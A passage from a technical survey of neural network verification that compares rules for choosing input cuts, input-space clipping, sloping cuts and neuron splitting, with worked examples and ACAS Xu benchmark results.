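Cutting the weak inputs first produces 256 boxes, and interval propagation gives each an upper bound above 3. Each box then needs the same proof as the original two-input problem. In the worst order, the loop produces the uniform grid. Breaking each tie at random gives about 284 boxes on average.

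### The widest interval

Cutting the widest interval takes almost no computation and guarantees that the loop terminates. But it uses no information about the network, and which input it picks depends on the inputs' units, which matters in the standard benchmark for this kind of verification.

That benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* describes it as a set of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with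 the lowest score.

In one of the benchmark's properties, the distance ranges over 60,760 units, the speeds over 1,100 and 1,200, and each angle over 6.28 radians. A loop that compared these widths directly would cut the distance 14 times and each speed 8 times before cutting either angle. Those 30 cuts could produce 2³⁰ boxes, or about a billion, if none closed earlier. Rescaling every input to the same range fixes this, but as the ten-input example shows, inputs with equal ranges can have very different effects.

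### Influence scores

ReluVal, the tool that introduced symbolic intervals, estimates how much each input can change the output. For a given box, it works as follows:

1. Record the possible slopes of each ReLU neuron on the box: 1 if the neuron is active throughout, 0 if it is inactive throughout, and the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable.
2. Multiply these slopes by the weights, working backwards from the outputs. For each input xᵢ, this gives an interval that contains every value of the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ on the box.
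3. Multiply the largest absolute value in that interval by the width of xᵢ, and cut the input with the highest product.

One backward pass scores all the inputs, so choosing a cut takes about as much computation as bounding a box by interval propagation. In the ten-input example, the derivative lies between 0 and 2 for x₁ and between −1 and 1 for x₂. It is 0.001 for each weak input. The scores are 2, 1 and 0.001, so the loop cuts x₁. On the half that stays open, x₁ and x₂ tie with a score of 1. Cutting x₂ next gives three boxes and cutting x₁ again gives four, and in both cases the loop never cuts a weak input.

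(The printed pseudocode in the ReluVal paper multiplies the width by the upper end of the derivative interval instead of the largest absolute value. An input whose derivative lies between −5 and 0.1 would then score 0.1 per unit of width when it should score 5.)

The same derivative intervals sometimes make cuts unnecessary. If the derivative for an input never changes sign on a box, the output is monotone in that input, so its extremes occur at the ends of the input's interval. ReluVal then replaces the interval with its two end points. In the example, y never decreases as x₁ increases, so setting x₁ = 1 is enough to find an upper bound. The two ReLU terms become ReLU(1 − x₂), which is at most 1, and ReLU(x₂ − 1), which is always 0. Interval propagation then gives an upper bound of 2.008 without any cuts.

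This shortcut is safe for a limit on one output, but it can fail when the specification compares two outputs. Suppose that y₁ = min(2x, 1) must not exceed y₂ = x + 0.1 for any x in [0, 1]. Neither output decreases as x increases, and the requirement holds at both ends of the interval, but it fails at x = 0.5, where y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0.6. For comparisons like this, the derivative of y₁ − y₂ has to keep the same sign across the interval, and here it changes from 1 to −1.

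In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) criticise influence scores for two reasons. The bound on the derivative may be very loose, and even where it is accurate, the steepest slope may occur only in a tiny part of the box. For example, if y = x₁ + 10 × ReLU(x₂ − 0.99) on the unit square, the score is 10 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, yet x₂ can change the output by at most 0.1, while x₁ can change it by 1.

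### Trying every cut

A more direct way to choose is to estimate the result of each possible cut. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, call this smart branching. As in their earlier work, they reduce the specification to a single number that is positive for permitted outputs. For each input i, the program then halves the box along that input and computes a quick lower bound on this number for both halves. If the two bounds are aᵢ and bᵢ, it cuts the input with the largest value of

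min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

The program scores each cut by the worse of its two halves. Once it has the ranges of the hidden neurons, each quick bound takes one backward pass through a linear relaxation. After choosing a cut, it computes tighter bounds on the two new boxes with a linear-programming solver.

Suppose interval propagation supplies the quick bounds in the ten-input example. Cutting x₁ gives upper bounds on y of 2.008 and 2.508. Cutting x₂ gives 2.508 for both halves, and cutting a weak input leaves the worse half at 3.008. The weak inputs therefore score worst, but x₁ and x₂ tie because the rule uses only the worse half, even though cutting x₁ would verify the other half immediately. Bunel and colleagues mention two alternative scores, the larger of the two lower bounds and their product. The first would favour x₁ here, because a larger lower bound in their formulation corresponds to a smaller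 upper bound on y.

With n inputs, each decision requires 2n quick bounds. ACAS Xu needs only 10, but an MNIST image in which all 784 pixels can change needs 1,568. The rule also evaluates only one cut at a time, so it may give little guidance when no single cut helps much but two together would.

### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues predict the effect of each cut without computing new bounds on the two halves. Their verifier bounds every hidden neuron by solving linear programs for the smallest and largest values the neuron can take under a relaxation of the network. The constraints include the limits of the input box. For each solution, the solver also returns each constraint's shadow price, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves.

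For the first hidden layer, these prices directly show how much a neuron's range would shrink if one face of the box moved inwards. In later layers, the relaxation itself depends on the ranges of earlier neurons, so the method uses the chain rule to pass the rates forward through the network. It can then estimate the range from l to u of every hidden neuron after a face has moved to the middle of the box, which is what a cut does. The program cuts the input that gives the smallest value of

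sum of |l| × u over all neurons that would still be unstable

The relaxation of an unstable ReLU fills the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, which has area |l| × u/2. The rule is therefore to make the cut that leaves the least total triangle area. In the ten-input example, the total for the first box is 2. A cut on x₁ or x₂ would reduce it to 1, and a cut on a weak input would leave it unchanged.

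A verifier that already solves the linear programs can get the shadow prices with almost no extra computation. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it can require 600 linear programs per box. It would make little sense to add these programs to a verifier that uses interval propagation just to choose a cut. A shadow price is also a local rate, so its predictions are least reliable for large changes such as a bisection, which removes half of an interval.

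### Learning a rule from examples

The rules so far are hand-designed formulas. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, instead tune the parameters of a rule on a set of training problems. They use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good parameters when each trial is slow and gives no derivatives. The tuned rule then works on new networks and properties.

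Their tool, Charon, checks whether a classifier gives every input in a region the correct label. It first searches for the input with the smallest value of

score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

If this value is zero or negative, the tool has found a violation. Otherwise, it passes the input to the learned rule as a clue to where a violation is most likely. The rule chooses a bounding method and, if that method can't determine whether the region contains a violation, a way to divide the region in two.

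Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal in tests on hundreds of properties of image classifiers. The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of cuts contributed, because Charon also searches for violations with gradients and switches between bounding methods. A learned rule may also work poorly on problems unlike those in its training set, a risk that the fixed formulas don't have.

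### Scoring what the specification constrains

The loop uses the specification to decide whether to cut a box, but its rule for choosing an input may not use the specification. The widest-interval rule depends only on the box. Shadow prices also depend on the network, but the sum weights all hidden neurons equally, including any that don't affect the constrained outputs. Smart branching and Charon use the specification by measuring progress towards proving or violating it.

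Influence scores can be computed with or without regard to the specification. ReluVal's formula ignores it and uses an input's largest effect on any output. An input that raises all five ACAS Xu scores by the same amount never changes the advice, yet it may have the highest influence score.

A worked example from Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, makes the difference concrete. Let a and b each range over [−1, 1], and suppose the specification requires y₀ ≤ y₁, where

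y₀ = 3a + 2b − 2 and y₁ = a + 2b

The separate bounds on the outputs, [−7, 3] for y₀ and [−3, 3] for y₁, are too wide to prove the requirement. But the difference y₀ − y₁ equals 2a − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the requirement holds. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, adds a final layer to the network to compute such differences.

Scoring inputs by their influence on the difference between the outputs, rather than on each output separately, can change which input is cut first. For inputs a and b, the influence scores are 4 and 0 on the difference, but 6 and 4 on the separate outputs. If both outputs contained 4b instead of 2b, b would score 8 on the separate outputs, and the loop would cut it first even though it cancels out of the difference. That cut would tighten both bounds if the bounding method treated the outputs separately, but it would be wasted if the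 method bounded their difference. The score should therefore use the same combination of outputs as the bound.

For example, properties 1 and 2 of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties start from the same box, in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, and property 2 requires that this score is not the highest of the five. A rule that ignores the specification makes the same first cut for both. None of these papers compares the same rule with and without the specification, so it is unclear how many boxes using the specification would save.

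### Tests on the aircraft networks

The ReluVal paper compares choosing inputs by influence score with cutting them in a fixed order. Using influence scores made the tree of boxes 10.85% shallower on average and reduced running time by up to 96%. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with depth, so a slightly shallower tree can save a lot of time. But an 11% drop in depth would explain a 96% reduction, which is 25-fold, only in trees about 43 levels deep, so the figure probably reflects the hardest cases. The monotonicity shortcut reduced average depth by only 0.5% but running time by 17%. The paper gives no box counts for either test.

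Bunel and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because their two input-cutting programs differ only in the rule for choosing which input to cut. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, smart branching needed about a tenth as many boxes as cutting the widest interval, and it was no slower per box, at 1.81 seconds against 2.11. The ten quick bounds computed for each cut evidently take little time compared with the linear programs that follow. On the full set of 188 problems, the smart-branching program settled 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% in two hours, though the two tools differ in much more than the choice of cuts.

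Rubies-Royo and colleagues kept everything the same except the rule, and compared shadow prices with influence scores. Both versions used linear programs for the output bounds and had three hours per network:

| Property | Networks | Boxes, influence | Boxes, shadow prices | Time with shadow prices, relative to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2 (violated) | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
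| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808 (timed out) | 1,210 | under 0.68 |
| 8 (violated) | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The row for property 2 includes only the networks that both versions settled. Neither version settled property 7, which covers the full range of both angles and almost every distance and speed.

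(These counts seem to be all the boxes examined, added up over the networks. A completed proof on one starting box examines an odd number of boxes, so the total should be odd for 45 networks and even for 42, as it is. Property 6 has an even total with shadow prices because its input set consists of two separate boxes.)

Choosing cuts by shadow prices instead of influence scores reduced the number of boxes for every property that both versions proved, by between 2% and 65%. Running time usually fell by slightly less. Shadow prices did clearly worse only on property 8. This is weak evidence against the rule because the property is false, and a lucky order of visits can then matter more than good cuts. Property 2 is also false for these networks, but it covers more cases. On that property, the search found violations in 32 of 34 networks with shadow prices and 30 with influence scores.

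Smart branching beat the widest interval, and shadow prices beat influence scores, but these results don't give an overall ranking because Bunel and colleagues describe the shadow-price method but don't test it.

The amount of computation per box can also matter more than the rule for choosing the input. ReluVal settled property 6 in 47 seconds with influence scores and symbolic intervals, while influence scores with linear programs did not settle it in three hours. On property 9, ReluVal took over four hours, and both versions with linear programs finished within three. The comparison is rough because ReluVal is a parallel C program and the other two are single-threaded Python, but it shows that neither fast bounds nor tight ones are always better.

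If cutting inputs doesn't suit a network, a good rule for choosing which one to cut can't make up for that. Bunel and colleagues also built small networks, with 5 to 25 inputs, in which the neurons in each layer are highly correlated. Both of their input-cutting programs, including the one with smart branching, did worst on these networks, and splitting on neurons worked better.

### A simple rule still in use

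Despite these results, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) still cuts the widest interval. The method first runs the verifier Marabou on the whole box with a time limit. If Marabou times out, the method cuts the widest interval at its midpoint and runs Marabou on each half with a limit 1.5 times as long. It also keeps a record of the combinations of active and inactive neurons it has ruled out, since a combination that is impossible on a box is impossible on both halves.

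The test used 491 problems from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. Reusing the ruled-out combinations reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. With a 20-minute limit per problem, the program solved all 491 problems with reuse and 489 without it, so the simple rule was good enough here.

They did not test another rule, but smart branching seems well suited to this kind of verifier. The time limit starts at 5 seconds, rises to 7.5 seconds for each half after the first cut, and keeps growing with later cuts. With only four inputs, smart branching would need eight quick bounds to choose a cut, which should take far less time than a single unnecessary run.

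## Discarding safe inputs and cutting at an angle

Even with well-chosen cuts, the loop keeps an entire box whenever its output bound touches the unsafe set, although the same computation may have already proved most of the box safe.

The example network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₁ shows how wasteful this can be. On the full unit square, CROWN gives y ≤ 1 + x₁. If the specification forbids outputs of 1.95 and above, the test fails because the bound reaches 2 at x₁ = 1. But the bound also proves that every input with x₁ below 0.95 is safe. The loop would cut the square at x₁ = 0.5 without using this result. A verifier that used the bound as a constraint on the inputs could discard 95% of the square without any cuts.

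### Carrying the unsafe set back to the inputs

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, do this with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q

where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each variable β ranges from −1 to 1. A box is a zonotope with one vector along each axis. The verifier pushes a zonotope through the network as follows:

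1. At a linear layer, apply the weights to the centre and the vectors, and add the biases to the centre. The variables β stay the same.
2. At an activation function, enclose each neuron's curve between two parallel lines. The slope of the lines rescales the neuron's entries, and the gap between them adds one new variable.

At the end, the outputs are written in the same variables as the inputs, plus the new ones from step 2. If linear inequalities define the unsafe set, each becomes an inequality in these variables. The verifier then sets the new variables to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, which leaves a constraint on the inputs alone. Every unsafe input satisfies this constraint, so the verifier can discard any input that doesn't.

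The paper's example has two inputs, each ranging from −0.707 to 0.707, so x₁ = 0.707β₁ and x₂ = 0.707β₂. A linear layer rotates this square by 45 degrees and adds 1 to the first coordinate:

z₁ = 1 + (β₁ − β₂)/2 and z₂ = (β₁ + β₂)/2

A ReLU follows. Since z₁ is never negative, it passes through unchanged. But z₂ ranges over [−1, 1], and its ReLU lies between z₂/2 and z₂/2 + ½, which adds a variable β₃:

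y₁ = 1 + (β₁ − β₂)/2 and y₂ = ¼ + (β₁ + β₂)/4 + β₃/4

The unsafe set is y₁ ≥ 3/2. Substituting the formula for y₁ gives β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, so the unsafe inputs form a triangle in one corner, an eighth of the input space.

The constraint is exact here because y₁ doesn't depend on the unstable neuron. If the specification instead forbade y₂ ≥ ¾, the condition would be β₁ + β₂ + β₃ ≥ 2. Since β₃ is at most 1, the verifier could only discard inputs with β₁ + β₂ < 1. The truly unsafe inputs have β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.5, so the remaining triangle has four times the area of the unsafe region. A second pass removes the excess. In the triangle, β₁ and β₂ are both between 0 and 1, so z₂ is never negative, the neuron is no longer unstable, and the new constraint is exact. Koller and colleagues repeat the refinement eight times after each split.

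As with other linear relaxations, the input where the bound is worst is a candidate counterexample. If y₁ ≥ 3/2 is forbidden, this input has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, where y₁ is 2. (The printed formula for finding it has the opposite sign, so under the paper's own definition of the unsafe set, it would choose the opposite corner, where y₁ is 0.) On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, testing such inputs found 647 violations in the first 50 rounds, while a standard gradient-based attack found 257.

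After a refinement, the output bound covers only the inputs that remain. This is enough for a safety proof, because the discarded inputs are already known to be safe, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding the full range of a network's outputs.

### What the refinement saves

In the May 2025 version of the paper, Koller and colleagues measured the effect on two properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs. These are the average numbers of subproblems:

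| Refinement | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,073.4 | 24,785.6 |
| Directly from outputs to inputs | 406.9 | 1,983.0 |
| Layer by layer | 406.1 | 1,024.3 |

The layer-by-layer version carries the constraint back through each hidden layer, so at any layer only the errors from later layers loosen it. This version reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 24 on property 3 but only 2.6 on property 1.

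A later version of the paper reports a smaller gain from refinement, from 1,611.2 to 651.5 subproblems on average over the whole ACAS Xu benchmark. The gain was smaller partly because the baseline had improved. Without refinement, the whole benchmark now took about 300,000 subproblems, while property 3 alone had taken 1.1 million before. Much of this improvement probably came from a new rule for choosing cuts, which estimates how much the output zonotope would shrink if an input's range narrowed, instead of using the network's slope at the centre of the box. With refinement on in both cases, the new rule reduced the average from 8,580.5 subproblems to 620.3. On these networks, choosing better cuts helped more than discarding safe inputs.

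Fewer subproblems did not always mean less time. On the three benchmarks with the fewest inputs, the average time went up:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Subproblems, without and with refinement | Time, without and with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1,611.2 and 651.5 | 0.7 s and 0.8 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 38.0 and 31.5 | 0.4 s and 0.7 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 117.6 and 110.8 | 18.7 s and 36.1 s |

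Refinement did cut the time for the hardest ACAS Xu problem, from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. It also reduced the average time on all five of the other benchmarks, which have more inputs. On the sentence classifiers, the average time fell from 1.6 to 0.3 seconds, and the share of problems solved rose from 80.8% to 89.2%.

The extra time would be far greater if the tool handled the constraints exactly. It stores only a box around the remaining inputs, and finding the smallest such box takes two linear programs per variable. Koller and colleagues approximate it by solving each inequality for one variable at a time, with the other variables at their most favourable values. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, the linear programs took 823.3 seconds on average and the approximation took 1.0 second. The exact boxes barely reduced the average number of subproblems, from 277.6 to 277.0.

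Koller and colleagues compared the tool with the five best entrants in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. It solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all 186, and the other four solved between 179 and 185. Across eight benchmarks, the tool matched the best result on four and fell furthest behind on the sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN solved every problem. The tool ran on a laptop with a less powerful graphics card than the competition's servers, so the results may slightly understate its performance.

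### Clipping boxes with linear relaxations

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, added a similar step to α,β-CROWN, which went on to win VNN-COMP in 2025. A linear relaxation already bounds the output by a linear function of the inputs, so the constraint takes no extra computation to find. Suppose it shows that an input can be unsafe only if a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ t. For each input with a nonzero coefficient, the new limit is

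(t − the largest value the other terms can add up to) / aᵢ

This is a lower limit if aᵢ is positive and an upper limit if aᵢ is negative. Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. It is essentially the same one-variable calculation Koller and colleagues use. It gives the smallest box containing the part of the original box that satisfies a single constraint.

With outputs of 1.95 and above forbidden, repeating the CROWN bound and the clip on the example network gives:

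| | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| After one clip | [0.95, 1] | [0, 1] |
| After two | [0.974, 1] | [0, 0.055] |
| After three | [0.975, 1] | [0, 0.05] |

The last box is the smallest one that contains all the unsafe inputs, and the verifier reaches it without making any cuts. A random point in this box violates the specification half the time, compared with once in 1,600 tries on the full square.

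Clipping works less well when many inputs matter equally. Suppose each input ranges over [0, 1] and only inputs with x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ t can be unsafe. The new lower limit for each input is t − (n − 1), so clipping removes nothing unless t is above n − 1. When t is that high, the possibly unsafe part is less than 1/n! of the box. This fraction is 1/2 for two inputs and 1/362,880 for nine, so a relaxation could prove more than 99.999% of a nine-input box safe without clipping removing any of it. Inputs with larger coefficients are easier to clip, so the problem is smaller when a few inputs dominate.

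Clipping can remove more of a box if the box is cut first. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1 and must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8. Clipping the full square removes nothing, but in the half with x₁ ≤ 0.5, the constraint requires x₂ ≥ 0.3. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut each box before clipping it and apply the original box's constraint to both halves.

Their other method, complete clipping, also uses the sloping constraint directly to bound hidden neurons. In the zonotope example with y₂ ≥ ¾ forbidden, β₁ and β₂ range from 0 to 1 in the clipped box, so the box alone gives z₂ = (β₁ + β₂)/2 a lower bound of 0. Adding the constraint β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1 raises that bound to ½.

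For one constraint, finding such a bound is equivalent to the fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a bag with divisible goods in order of value per kilogram. The program starts at the corner of the box where the neuron's linear bound is lowest. If that corner breaks the constraint, the program moves the inputs one at a time, starting with those that help most to satisfy the constraint per unit increase in the bound, and stops as soon as the constraint holds. Sorting the n inputs is the slowest part, taking on the order of n log n steps. With several constraints, the program improves the bound using one constraint at a time, which always gives a valid bound but may not find the best one. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

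The table shows the total number of subproblems and the total time for the problems each version proved. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used in computer systems.

| | ACAS Xu | lsnc | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7.15 million, 281 s | 142 million, 115 s | 4.44 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping after cutting | 2.56 million, 150 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s |
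| Complete clipping | 1.53 million, 169 s | 5.33 million, 84 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Relaxed clipping saved time on all three. Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but it made each one slower. On lsnc, it cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 27 but the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it took 80% longer than no clipping. The times without clipping may come from a different computer, because the paper marks that row the same way as results taken from the competition. Clipping added only one proof, on ACAS Xu.

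The gains were larger on harder problems. One task was to certify that a neural controller keeps a drone stable in a vertical plane, a system whose state normally has six variables. Without clipping, the verifier hadn't finished after three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping, which involved 1.1 billion subproblems. For a larger set of states, the verifier finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

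Discarding inputs in this way predates both papers. Zhou and colleagues describe relaxed clipping as a generalisation of Contract-Simple, a 2020 method that shrinks a zonotope using one inequality on the output.

### Cutting along a slope

Clipping uses sloping constraints, but the cuts themselves are still parallel to the axes. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, argue that such cuts can be badly suited to a network. Their example is

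ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), with x and y each ranging over [0, 1]

This network computes max(x, y), so its output never exceeds 1. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2. A linear relaxation replaces the second ReLU with (y − x + 1)/2, which lowers the bound to 3/2.

Repeatedly halving the range of x and keeping the upper half gives a bound of 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1) after n cuts. The bound is 1.33 after one cut and 1.001 after ten, but it never reaches 1. Cutting y as well doesn't bring it to 1 either, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the second neuron stays unstable. If the box has sides p and q, the relaxation exceeds 1 by pq/(p + q).

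A single cut along y = x solves the problem. Where y ≥ x, the second neuron is active and the output is x + (y − x) = y. Where y ≤ x, it is inactive and the output is x. Neither x nor y can exceed 1, so the output can't either.

The example is extreme because the margin is zero. If the specification forbade outputs of 1.01 and above, the ordinary loop would succeed with 18 boxes, using the same relaxation and always cutting the longest side. The sloping cut would still need only two pieces.

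### Changing the basis

A sloping cut produces pieces that aren't boxes, while fast bounding methods expect boxes. Hjort and Rezine get around this by describing the inputs with new coordinates, one of which is perpendicular to the cut:

x′ = (y − x)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2

In the new coordinates, the cut is x′ = 0. The program adds a linear layer in front of the network to convert x′ and y′ back to x and y, then bounds the extended network on a box in the new coordinates. It finds this box by solving linear programs for the smallest and largest value of each new coordinate, given the old input ranges and all the cuts made so far. For the piece with y ≥ x, this gives x′ between 0 and 0.707 and y′ between 0 and 1.414.

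This new box has twice the area of the triangle it covers and includes points outside the original square. One of them is x = 0.5, y = 1.5, where the output is 1.5, so the bound is still 3/2. To finish the proof, the program returns to the original coordinates but still treats the second neuron as active. The output is then y, which is at most 1.

In this small example, the benefit comes entirely from fixing the neuron's state, which verifiers that branch on neurons could do without a change of basis. The change of basis is meant to help in larger networks, where the smaller region can also tighten the bounds on other neurons.

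Deeper in a network, a neuron's input isn't a linear function of the network's inputs. The verifier has only a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on it, so one cut can produce three pieces:

- Where the lower bound is at least 0, the neuron is active.
- Where the upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is inactive.
- In the strip between them, the neuron may still be unstable.

The program uses a linear program to check whether each piece contains any inputs, and drops the empty ones. These linear programs are small because their variables are the network's inputs, not its neurons. But the method can fail to terminate, since the middle strip may keep producing new strips.

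### Fewer splits, usually more time

Hjort and Rezine tested their tool, DCut, on ACAS Xu against ReluVal, which cuts one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.53% of all problems. On property 3, it needed fewer for all 39 networks in the results, and on property 1 for 38 of 44. In one of the largest savings, DCut proved property 3 for a network with 64 final subproblems, compared with about 33,000 for ReluVal. For another network, it proved property 1 with 17,532, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal.

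The sloping cuts may not account for all of DCut's improvement. DCut is built on ReluVal's code but uses the tighter linear relaxation from a later tool, Neurify, and reuses neuron bounds from earlier subproblems. Running DCut with ordinary cuts and the same relaxation would show how much the angle of the cuts contributes, but the paper doesn't include that test. The results also leave out, without explanation, one of the 45 networks for property 1 and three of the 42 on which ReluVal's developers had tested property 3.

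DCut's search trees were uneven. On property 1, its final subproblems were deeper on average than ReluVal's for 77% of the networks, although DCut usually had fewer of them. Hjort and Rezine suggest that the sloping cuts settle some regions early and leave only the difficult ones, or that DCut's rule for choosing a neuron makes poor progress on some branches.

DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal but was faster on only 11.58% of the problems. Hjort and Rezine attribute this to the linear programs. About nine in ten runs finished within 10 seconds, but the longest took 145.65 seconds.

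Complete clipping might avoid much of that computation. DCut's linear programs find the extremes of a linear function over a box with a few linear constraints, and Zhou and colleagues solve the same problem approximately on a graphics processor. An approximate answer would still be safe, because it could only make the new box slightly too large. Hjort and Rezine propose combining their cuts with α,β-CROWN but haven't tested the combination.

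## Verification with hundreds of inputs

The sloping cuts in DCut work by fixing the state of a neuron. Verifiers for image classifiers usually fix neuron states directly, without splitting the input box, because splitting one input at a time makes almost no progress when there are hundreds of inputs.

### Why halving one pixel barely helps

A typical specification for an image classifier lets every pixel vary a little and requires the label to stay the same. For a 28 × 28 MNIST image, that means 784 free inputs. To see what one cut achieves, take a network that averages 784 pixels, each rescaled to range over [−1, 1], and subtracts two identical neurons:

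s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₈₄)/784

y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s)

The output y is always 0, but a linear relaxation that treats the two neurons separately can prove only that y is at most |l|u/(u − l), where s ranges from l to u. This bound is 0.5 on the full box. Halving the range of one pixel reduces the absolute value of either the upper or lower end of s's range from 1 to 0.9987, which lowers the bound to 0.4997.

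The number of boxes needed for a proof depends on how far the bound has to fall:

| Forbidden outputs | Cuts in a row | Final boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.499 and above | 4 | 16 |
| 0.49 and above | 32 | about 4 billion |
| 0.45 and above | 157 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.3 and above | 628 | about 10¹⁸⁹ |

These counts assume that the loop cuts a different pixel each time, which narrows s fastest. A few boxes are lopsided enough to need fewer cuts, but in nearly all boxes the shifts of the individual pixels almost cancel out. With two inputs instead of 784, four boxes are enough even for the last row.

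Guidance does not reduce the work for the averaging network because the margin is the same everywhere. It can greatly reduce the work for other networks, but the number of inputs is still the exponent in the margin integral. For the averaging network, in nearly all cases, either the first bound nearly proves the property or splitting the pixels' ranges is impractical.

### Splitting on a neuron

Neuron splitting takes an unstable neuron with weighted sum z and creates two subproblems:

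- In the inactive case, the verifier adds the constraint z ≤ 0 and replaces the neuron's output with 0.
- In the active case, it adds z ≥ 0 and replaces the output with z.

In the first hidden layer, z is a weighted sum of the inputs, so one constraint on z can involve all 784 pixels. In the averaging network, both neurons are active if s ≥ 0, and y = s − s = 0. If s ≤ 0, both are inactive and y is again 0. The verifier can therefore prove every row of the table by solving two subproblems. In deeper layers, z is not linear in the inputs, but the verifier can still add the constraint to its relaxation.

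A linear-programming solver can handle these constraints directly, but it takes less computation to use multipliers, the β in the name α,β-CROWN. Wherever z ≥ 0, adding βz to the output y for some β ≥ 0 cannot decrease it. An upper bound on y + βz over the whole box is therefore also an upper bound on y in the active case. The verifier can adjust β to make this bound as low as possible, and it only has to work with boxes.

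For ReLU networks, neuron splitting eventually gives an exact answer. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear and a linear program can find its largest output. The bisection loop could not settle whether the earlier network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₁ stays below 2 on the unit square, but neuron splitting can. The only unsafe input is the corner (1, 0). Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the network computes 2x₁ − x₂, and the linear program returns exactly that corner. Running the network there confirms the violation.

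Finding the exact answer can take a very long time, because a network with N neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations of neuron states. The worst case now grows exponentially with the number of neurons instead of the number of inputs. Most combinations never come up in practice, because many neurons are stable from the start and each split can stabilise others. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, splitting a neuron's range tightens the relaxation but never makes it exact.

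### How the specification chooses the neuron

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a small network to show that the choice of neuron matters:

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]

The question is whether y can be −0.5 or less. It can, for example at (0.3, 0.7), where y is −0.6. If the verifier splits on ReLU(2x₁) first, it settles one half of the problem immediately, because when that neuron is inactive, x₁ ≤ 0, so the other neuron is inactive too and y = 0. Starting with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) settles neither half, because both contain inputs where y ≤ −0.5.

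(They also say that neither case of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) determines the state of the other neuron. This is wrong for the active case, where x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and ReLU(2x₁) must be active.)

If the specification instead forbids outputs of 0.1 and above, it is better to split on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) first. Then y = −ReLU(2x₁) when that neuron is inactive and y = −x₁ − x₂ when it is active. Neither exceeds 0, so two subproblems are enough to prove the network safe. Starting with ReLU(2x₁) takes three, because the relaxation's upper bound on y is still 0.5 in the active case, which must be split again.

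The selection rule BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the right choice in both cases. For an unstable neuron with range l to u and bias b, let λ = u/(u − l). Let ν be the rate at which the output approaches the unsafe set as the neuron's output rises, according to the relaxation. The score is

|min(λνb, (λ − 1)νb) + λ|l| × max(ν, 0)|

The quantity λ|l| is the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, which a split would remove. It counts only if ν is positive, because otherwise the upper line doesn't affect the bound. Both biases are 0 in the example, so the scores are:

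| Forbidden outputs | ReLU(2x₁) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and below | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and above | 0 | 2/3 |

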